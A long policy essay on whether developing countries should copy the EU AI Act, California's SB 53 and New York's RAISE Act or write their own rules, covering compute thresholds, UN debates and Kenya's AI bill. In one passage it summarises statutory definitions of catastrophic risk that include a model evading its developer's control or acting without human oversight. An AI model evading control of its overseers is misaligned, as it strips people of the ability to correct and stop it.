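# Should developing countries adopt US and EU AI safety rules or write their own?

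## What the EU and US rules require, and of whom

The European Union passed a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, in 2024. California followed in September 2025 with a much narrower law for companies that train the most powerful models, and New York enacted a similar one three months later. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America are now deciding whether to copy these rules, adapt them or write their own. Most of these governments run developing countries, meaning those the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. Apart from China, almost none of these countries has a company that trains models close to the most powerful.

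Debates about AI regulation often confuse two kinds of legal duty. Model rules apply to whoever builds a general-purpose model, one trained on broad data that can do many tasks and serve as the base for other systems. Use rules depend on what somebody does with an AI system, such as sorting job applicants or matching faces on a police camera. If a bank in Nairobi buys loan-screening software that a local start-up built on a Californian company's model, model rules bind the Californian company, while use rules bind the start-up as the provider (the firm that builds or sells the system) and the bank as the deployer (the firm that uses it in its own work). A government can adopt either kind without the other. The AI Act contains both, while the California and New York laws contain only model rules.

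### The AI Act's two tracks

The Act's rules on how AI is used begin with outright bans on practices including social scoring, software that harms people by manipulating them, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with some exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

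Next come high-risk systems, whose area of use brings heavier duties. A system can enter this class because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift; Annex I to the Act lists the product laws. Or it can enter because its purpose falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water and electricity
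- education
- employment
- essential services, including welfare benefits, credit scoring, and life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Farming is not one of the eight areas on the list. A system that does only a narrow preparatory task in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk label, unless it profiles people.

Providers have most of the duties. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, check the training data for gaps and bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. Providers can usually do this themselves, but some systems need an outside body designated by the state. Deployers have fewer duties.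 They must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs and report serious incidents. Public bodies, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use.

Some firms in developing countries already have these duties. According to the law firm Cooley, the Act applies to companies anywhere that place AI systems on the EU market. A Vietnamese or Kenyan provider with customers in the EU must therefore comply, whatever laws its own country passes.

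The Act's model rules apply regardless of how a model is later used. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

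A local firm that adapts somebody else's model will rarely fall under these model rules. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested treating such a firm as the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, needs far less.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how companies should carry out the model duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and a longer chapter on safety and security is for those whose models carry systemic risk. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to define in advance which risks it will not accept, test the model against those limits, and send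 the results to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. The code is soft law, meaning it has no legal penalties of its own, but the duties it covers do carry fines. A country that copied the Act's model chapter without the code would have the duties but little guidance on how to meet them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

European legislators amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's high-risk duties were due to start. In the preamble, the legislators wrote that they were delaying those duties because the technical standards for compliance and the national supervisory authorities were both behind schedule, which had resulted in "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

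| Date | What applies | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans; duty to train staff in AI ("AI literacy") | Softer literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models | Date unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the marking of AI-generated content; Commission's power to fine model providers | Generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
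| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New ban |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national regulatory sandboxes | One year later than planned |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the Annex III areas | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

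The Omnibus delayed the Act's rules on uses of AI but left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. The rules that bind a few large developers are therefore in force, while the high-risk rules, which would bind a bank, a school or a small software company, are still a year or more away. A developing country that enacted the high-risk chapter today with immediate effect would be applying it before any EU member state does.

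Some duties also changed in substance. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Mid-sized firms gained concessions that the Act had reserved for small ones. The new ban, by contrast, tightens the rules. It covers both tools built to undress people in photographs and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement of 29 June 2026, confirmed that regulatory sandboxes will come later in many member states. In these supervised trials, a firm may test a product under relaxed or adapted rules.

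The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Office now supervises the system too, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. Its officials can demand documents, inspect and seal premises, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

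### The American rules

Congress has not passed a general AI law that other countries could copy. The US instead has a handful of state laws and some presidential orders, and the federal government is contesting part of the state legislation.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, those at or near the best available, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Every developer of such models must publish a short report with each new one, giving its intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions. A "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the results,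 uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. An unfair loan refusal or a wrongful arrest after a bad face match falls far outside this definition. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the concept has no direct counterpart in the EU regime, so a country cannot simply merge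 the two sets of reporting duties.

SB 53 also sets no safety standard of its own. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to publish one or for breaking the one it published. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Penalties for breaching the publication and reporting duties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe them. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. Much of the law's force therefore has to come from publicity. The law firm DWT (2025) contrasts this with the AI Act, which sends comparable disclosures to regulators instead of the public.

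New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the overhauled version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the result closely tracks California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its enforcement provisions are stronger:

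- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing it or of having good reason to believe it happened.
- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and the large developers pay its running costs.
- Those developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts, renewed every two years, before they may develop or deploy a frontier model in the state.
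- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The main federal instrument on frontier models is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. The scheme applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates using a classified test of a model's skill in cyberattack and defence. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance. Another government could copy the order, but would have little use for it without an agency able to run such tests or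 a developer with reason to cooperate.

The state laws may not last in their present form. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) recounts that in December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judged too burdensome. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law regulates how AI is used and is closer to the AI Act's high-risk chapter than to SB 53.

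Members of Congress have drafted federal replacements for state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft from June. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. In December, after the midterm elections, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) judged that the new Congress would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. A country that models its law on SB 53 would be copying a law that Congress could override within a few years.

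### How rules travel

European rules often spread without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. In its de facto form, companies that must meet EU rules in Europe find it cheaper to meet them everywhere, so people elsewhere benefit even if their own governments do nothing. In its de jure form, other states write EU rules into their own law. The EU's 2016 data protection regulation, the GDPR, spread in both ways.

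It is disputed whether the de facto form will work for AI. Christoph, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that AI compliance is easier to divide by market than data protection was. Firms rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR, and running a weaker parallel system elsewhere made no commercial sense. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full European paperwork only to Europeans. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. Both could be right about different duties. Safety training that changes a model may carry over to other markets, while a bank's impact assessment or a customer's right to an explanation will not. If so, a developing country has most to gain from writing its own rules on how AI is used.

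The de jure form has been uneven. Few states have copied binding model rules, though Kenya and Nigeria are drafting demanding duties for providers.

A legal transplant is a law taken from one country's legal system into another's. New York's borrowing from California is a small example. Its bill copies a phrase from the Californian text, listing advances in "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI for New Yorkers. But New York's legislators changed the enforcement provisions to suit a financial regulator the state already had. The state also had the lawyers, the tax base and the presence of AI companies to make enforcement work.

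Those advantages are part of regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, money, skills, powers and independence a state has to apply its rules. The EU and US regimes depend on a lot of it. European enforcement needs inspectors, technical standards and bodies competent to assess a biometric system. New York can make developers pay for their supervisor because they want to do business there. Even EU member states, which include some of the richest countries in the world, set up their authorities late.

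Supporters of adopting foreign rules point out that the most capable models come from two countries while the risks reach everyone. They argue that a person in Dhaka who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty system has the same claim to protection as a person in Dublin. European and American legislators have already paid for years of drafting and consultation, and a poorer state can use the result for free. Shared definitions let local companies sell abroad with one set of documents and let regulators use one another's findings. A small country has little influence over a large developer, but it may gain some by asking for what the EU or California already requires. On this view, waiting for an ideal domestic law leaves people unprotected, and a weak authority with a good statute can develop the capacity to enforce it over time.

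Supporters of local rules reply that a law reflects the priorities of the country where it was written. Schwab and colleagues observe that for many governments the more pressing question is how to get a fair share of AI's benefits, through access to computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. They also cite Okolo and Raji on how little weight such priorities carry in international AI governance. No African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty open to countries worldwide. Copied rules on AI models may apply to nobody in the country that adopts them, while copied rules on AI use apply to local start-ups and public services that have no compliance department. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and nearly every AI company in a developing country fits that description. On this view,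 a government does better to start from harms it can document and laws it already enforces, and to add only duties that its own officials can check.

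## Rules for frontier models in countries that build none

In September 2026, Finland and Norway asked the world's governments to support stronger control of frontier models. Most of those governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but their citizens use the models and are exposed to their risks. The debate that followed was about both safety and who decides which models other countries may have.

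### The Finland–Norway call and the speeches at the UN

The two countries published their appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross a capability threshold.

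The call has no legal force, and its signatories did not specify who would make the testing mandatory. Neither the US nor China signed at launch. The only African signatories were the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and no leader from Latin America or South Asia signed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries and the Commission had signed by the next day.

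Developing countries took very different positions in that week's speeches, which are collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Barbados and South Africa asked for a part in making the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape", and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked Africa's claim to a role with its critical minerals. India's S. Jaishankar defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deployment strategies.

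Nigeria and Argentina were more hostile to regulation. Vice President Kashim Shettima told the Assembly that Nigeria would "refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". President Javier Milei promised that Argentina would not regulate preemptively and would offer tax incentives and limited liability to companies operating with AI agents.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". At the same session, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to poorer states receiving standards they had little part in writing. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, contrasted such demands with President Trump's dismissal of AI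 risk as a "hoax".

Speeches are weak evidence of what a government will do at home. While Shettima was warning against paranoia, Nigeria's legislature had a bill before it that would require AI providers to carry out risk assessments, according to Schwab and colleagues. South Africa's president signed the call five months after his government withdrew its own draft AI policy.

Dar's warning contains a serious argument that a rule written for safety could also protect the position of today's leading companies. Suppose states agreed to ban the release of any model above a certain capability unless it passed a set of tests. The leading companies already have such models, staff who can run the tests and governments able to negotiate the terms. A later entrant from Karachi or São Paulo would have none of these. The Finland–Norway text partly answers this objection. Its signatories said that tighter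 oversight must not leave some countries further behind in sharing AI's benefits, and that every region should have expertise and trusted evaluation. They made no specific commitment on access to models or computing power.

Two months later, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Participants supported an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), they also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September call.

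UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop an AI safety framework with independent oversight within a year. He called AI's spread "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to broker any agreement.

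More seats at such meetings may not bring much more influence. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) argues that many countries can formally take part while a few powers still control the infrastructure, the agenda and the concepts. Spiniello sees the African Union's AI strategy as a way for African states to agree on priorities before the final stages of international negotiations.

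### Whom a compute threshold would catch

Whether a copied model rule would burden local firms depends largely on how it picks out the models it covers. The EU and California both use training compute, with thresholds of 10^25 operations for systemic risk and 10^26 for frontier models. A standard approximation is enough to place most models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these active parameters go into the formula.

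Training a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 600 billion operations per token. The total passes 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 167 trillion.

China is the only developing country with companies close to the frontier, so a Chinese model is a hard test of the claim that these thresholds miss developing countries. DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, stated in a December 2024 technical report that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's.

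| Case | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of EU systemic-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 (illustrative) | 37 billion | 1 billion | 2.2 × 10^20 | 0.002% |
| Small national-language model (illustrative) | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Model at the EU threshold | 100 billion | 16.7 trillion | 10^25 | 100% |
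| Model at California's threshold | 100 billion | 167 trillion | 10^26 | 1,000% |

These estimates are low because the formula leaves out later reinforcement learning, on which laboratories now spend heavily. The V3 figures are also two years old. A successor with twice the active parameters and twice the data would take 1.3 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but far below the threshold in California's law.

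Outside China, few companies in developing countries have anything like DeepSeek's resources. The US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). That leaves about 5% for all other countries, including rich ones such as Japan and the Gulf states.

A determined government or a large company could still reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek estimated that the computing for V3 cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding staff and earlier experiments. At the same efficiency, a training run at the threshold would cost about $17 million. A law with this threshold could therefore apply to a national champion in a few years, even if it burdens no local company today.

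The start-up in the table's first row is much more typical. Suppose it downloads the publicly available weights of DeepSeek-V3 and trains the model further on a billion tokens of customer conversations in Bengali or Hausa. The European Commission's guidelines would treat the start-up as the provider of a new model if it used more than a third of the original compute. To reach that threshold, it would have to train on almost 5 trillion tokens, roughly 5,000 times as many as it has. If a firm cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10^23 operations for models without systemic risk. The start-up would use only about 1/150 of that.

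A country that copied the AI Act's whole model chapter would impose the basic duties even on a university consortium or start-up building a small model for its own languages. The guidelines generally treat a model that can produce text as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations, and a model with 10 billion parameters passes that threshold after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. Publishing the model as open source would remove the documentation duties, but the developer would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. These duties are modest compared with the high-risk rules, but they would fall on projects that governments say they want.

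Local firms face a larger risk from model rules that have no threshold. Schwab and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied define general-purpose AI or a close equivalent. Fifteen of the 17 determine which models are covered using a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use compute. "Generative AI" is the most common defined term, and it covers a fine-tuned customer-service chatbot as well as a frontier model.

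A developing country could copy California's law, or the EU's systemic-risk tier, at almost no cost to its own companies for now. But it should expect to gain little control, because the companies covered would all be foreign, and Schwab and colleagues say such a state "cannot license or tax" them.

### What governments have enacted so far

Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. Six are developing countries: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded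 a confirmed absence.

Researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Of these, 85 (22%) were in binding law, and more than half of those belonged to the EU or Brazil. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. Among the developing countries, Brazil had 18 binding provisions, Peru had a criminal statute and India had a single provision. Kenya had a strategy, a code of practice and a bill covering all four areas, but none of them was binding. Nigeria had only a bill, and South Africa had no provisions in any area.

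Brazil's binding rules apply to courts using AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, among others. None requires the developer of a general-purpose model to test it. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation in the sample, only six were binding, and only two of those applied to the company that built the model.

According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the detailed findings count two such duties, one in the AI Act and one in Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The wording of Article 30 largely resolves the conflict in the abstract's favour. Under the version enacted in January 2025, a business that develops, uses or provides "high-impact" AI must endeavour to have it tested and certified beforehand, but need not succeed. Whether AI counts as high-impact also depends on the area of use, such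 as health care or lending, so the article is closer to a rule about uses than a rule about models.

South Korea, like the EU, has binding rules for AI models. Article 32 of the Korean law requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of systems trained with very large amounts of compute. An enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and a system must also be state of the art and capable of severe effects. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be classed as a systemic risk under EU law but would not be covered by Article 32. For a developing country that wants model rules without burdening its own laboratories, South Korea's three-part test is a better template than the EU's single compute threshold.

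The figures measure legal texts, and practice can differ. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", whatever its legal form. The researchers also acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act, which helps explain the EU's high scores. And they chose the sample deliberately, so the 22% figure is weak evidence about the many smaller developing countries outside it. But the gap between the EU and everyone else on testing is too wide for these choices alone to explain.

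### Relying on safety work done for Europe

If the EU already makes developers test their models, other countries may be able to benefit without passing any law. The best support for such free-riding is Iradukunda's argument that the Code of Practice works at the level of the model. Suppose a developer finds, while testing to meet EU rules, that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and retrains the model to remove the ability. The developer has no reason to keep a more dangerous version for Ghana, so Ghanaians gain as much as Germans without their government having spent anything.

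This works best for catastrophic risks, which are the main subject of the rules for AI models and the hardest for a small regulator to examine. Repeating the tests in Accra would add little. But the protection has several gaps, starting with its legal basis. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give codes of practice general validity, and no official technical standard for general-purpose models exists yet. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the most detailed safety commitments bind only the companies that sign the code.

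Many safeguards are also separate from the model. Companies filter requests, check accounts and monitor for misuse, and they can do this differently in different countries, so the same model may have weaker protection in Ghana than in Germany. European officials have little reason to insist on tests in Hausa or Bengali. When something goes wrong, the developer must report it to the EU's AI Office but has no duty to tell a health ministry in Africa.

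These gaps are consistent with Christoph's argument that companies can comply with each market's rules separately. Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, whose developers may eventually have to change the model itself to comply. Even if they do, a developing country should not expect to receive the information that European regulators get.

A country that builds no frontier models could adopt a small rule requiring any developer that sells them there to send the government the reports and incident notices the developer already prepares for Brussels or publishes in California. This would add little work for the developer and none for local start-ups. The government would still need someone able to understand the reports, and a company might leave a small market rather than share confidential findings. Companies would find it harder to refuse several countries asking together, for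 example through the African Union.

Free-riding also leaves the decisions to others. European legislators can weaken the rules for reasons that have nothing to do with Ghana, as they did when they postponed the high-risk duties. Priorities can also differ widely, as Okolo and Raji (2026) show in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. The African Union's strategy lists environmental harm, unemployment and the loss of indigenous knowledge among AI's risks, alongside familiar concerns such as bias and data protection. A frontier developer could pass every European safety test without considering most of these risks.

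### Governing deployment instead

Leicht argues that states without a frontier developer should stop trying to constrain the companies that build the models and put their effort into how people and organisations use AI. Leicht's reasons, as Schwab and colleagues summarise them, are that the EU's enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that no international agreement can bind a US government that treats control of domestic AI as a strategic necessity.

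Most of the governments in the sample already restrict how AI is used. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About four in five of the institutions involved in governing general-purpose AI existed before they took on that role, and many already supervise the banks, platforms or public offices that use it. A central bank, for example, has a register of lenders, staff who inspect them and the power to withdraw a licence, so it can regulate how lenders use a model even if the model was built abroad.

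The weakness of relying on an existing regulator is that it usually acts on triggers written for older problems. A duty to report data breaches, for example, will not apply when a model gives thousands of farmers bad advice without exposing anyone's data. Regulators can fix some of this by rewriting the trigger. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told the institutions it supervises to file reports through its existing channel when a suspicion involves generative AI or deepfakes.

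Leicht's evidence from Europe is less convincing. Leicht cites the AI Act's repeated delays as a sign that the European approach has faltered. But the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses, the kind Leicht favours, and left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. A few large developers were easier to bring under the law on time than thousands of employers, banks and schools. Rules on uses need more regulatory capacity, which a developing country that follows Leicht's advice will have to find.

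Deployment rules also cannot prevent some dangers. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety training, while people may produce them anywhere the model is available. A government can prosecute the person who makes the images, but only the developer can remove the model's ability to make them. The same is true of help with weapons. With an open-weight model, a regulator may have no company to supervise between the developer and the user.

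There is a strong case for a poor state to concentrate its own spending on regulating deployment, but a much weaker one for ignoring model rules altogether. A finance ministry with five spare officials will protect more people by assigning them to oversee credit scoring than to test frontier models. The country still has an interest in somebody doing that testing, which is one reason Kenya and South Africa might sign an international call for control without having a domestic model law.

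### When another government cuts off access

Developing countries depend on decisions made elsewhere for access to frontier models as well as for their safety. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US. The government relied on export controls, the laws that restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The European AI Forum, which campaigns for home-grown European AI, described the order in a press release calling for an emergency summit.

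Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. It came ten days after Trump signed an executive order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of frontier models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days before losing permission to offer it abroad, so few customers could have come to depend on it. The effects would be far worse if a government withdrew a model that hospitals, banks and tax offices had used for a year.

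Developing countries could not have secured continued service by copying an existing law. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 set rules for how developers manage risk, but neither gives foreign customers a right to continued service. A Kenyan law cannot bind the US Commerce Department, and Anthropic would have had to obey the US government regardless of its contracts or other countries' laws.

The episode is also relevant to Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping. In June, the US had no binding federal law on frontier models and belonged to no international body that could restrict them, but it could still cut off the rest of the world because it controlled the company. An international institution might add another barrier to access, as Dar feared. It could also limit the US's power to cut off access if member states agreed on published criteria, notice periods and a way to appeal. Without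 such terms, poorer countries have reason to want a say in the institution before they support it.

A memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes a dilemma for mid-sized economies. They can adopt foreign frontier systems and accept the risk that the states controlling those systems will restrict the service or withhold the best capabilities, or they can limit adoption and fall behind. The memo proposes that several such countries pool computing power, energy, data and skilled people to train a frontier model together. The Paris Peace Forum's blueprint for this plan relies on more than €20 billion of European computing infrastructure. Outside China, no group of developing countries has anything comparable. The regional pools proposed in Bridgetown would be more useful for running and adapting existing models than for competing with Anthropic or OpenAI.

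Rules on how models are used offer cheaper protection. A central bank can require lenders to show that they could keep operating if they suddenly lost access to a foreign model, and a health ministry can write the same condition into its contracts. The fallback could be an open-weight model stored on local servers, since no government can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. It would probably be less capable than the model it replaced, and the hospital or bank would have to maintain the fallback model's safeguards without the developer's help.

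## Kenya's AI bill and the cost to local developers

A Kenyan senator has proposed a law close to what Leicht recommends. The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would regulate people who build and use AI systems in Kenya, and it has no separate rules for general-purpose models. Its drafters borrowed the risk tiers of the EU AI Act and added priorities of their own, including farming. In October a Senate committee opposed the bill, saying it would be too heavy a burden on the country's young AI companies.

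### From publication to rejection

Senator Karen Nyamu, who holds a seat filled by party nomination, published the bill on 19 February 2026. It had its first reading on 2 April, and the Senate's ICT committee had until 2 May to report on it, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The committee missed that deadline by months. *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens* (Ngugi, 2026) reported on 21 April that the committee had only just begun to invite public comments.

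Senator Nyamu defended the bill in a March radio interview (The Standard, *Kenya's AI Bill explained*). She argued that Parliament had passed the existing data protection and information technology laws before anyone foresaw AI's effects, and that Kenya needed a law based on international practice. *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* (Nyarangi, 2026) also reported that the bill was meant to bring Kenya into line with global standards.

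The government's ICT ministry was already consulting on a national AI policy with KICTAnet, a Kenyan network of technology-policy specialists. In May, Orembo (2026) warned in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* that the bill could overtake this work. In an earlier attempt at AI legislation, the Robotics Society of Kenya petitioned in 2023 for a law requiring robotics and AI businesses to register with the government. Technology experts opposed the proposal, and it never got past a draft.

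The committee reached a similar conclusion about Nyamu's bill. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported on 16 October that members found the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too strict, and feared they would drive local developers out of the market. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported another objection on 4 December: the committee wanted a national policy before any legislation. Nyamu could address the first objection by cutting the penalties and exempting small firms, but the second would delay even a much lighter bill until the ministry finishes its policy.

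There is no sign yet that the full Senate has voted. In December, Whitehead still described the committee's position as a recommendation. Mzalendo's bill tracker entry, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), showed the bill awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote, when last updated on 10 August. Even if senators overruled their committee, the National Assembly would also have to consider the bill because it concerns county governments, according to Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*.

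Some press accounts do not match the bill the Senate received. HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) and Ngugi, writing in October, both listed a separate AI Authority, and Ngugi also mentioned fines based on a company's turnover. Oraro & Company Advocates' *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a law firm's commentary that reprints the text clause by clause, shows one new office, one advisory committee and no turnover-based fine, as does the Senate's own digest. The bill also does not require official approval before launch, although the headline of TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* (2026) implies that it does. The offence is to deploy a high-risk system without first assessing its risks and acting on the results, and a company can do both itself.

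### What the bill would require

The bill would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The president would choose the Commissioner from three candidates put forward by the Public Service Commission, subject to Parliament's approval. The Office could enter premises after reasonable notice, demand records, issue orders and impose administrative fines at rates set later by regulation. A ten-member committee, with one seat for the technology industry, would advise the Office.

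The Commissioner would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- Unacceptable risk, for systems that pose "severe threats", which would be illegal.
- High risk, for systems in critical sectors. The bill names agriculture, health, education, jobs, finance, security and government services, and its wording leaves room for others.
- Limited risk, where the dangers are moderate.
- Minimal risk, where they are negligible.

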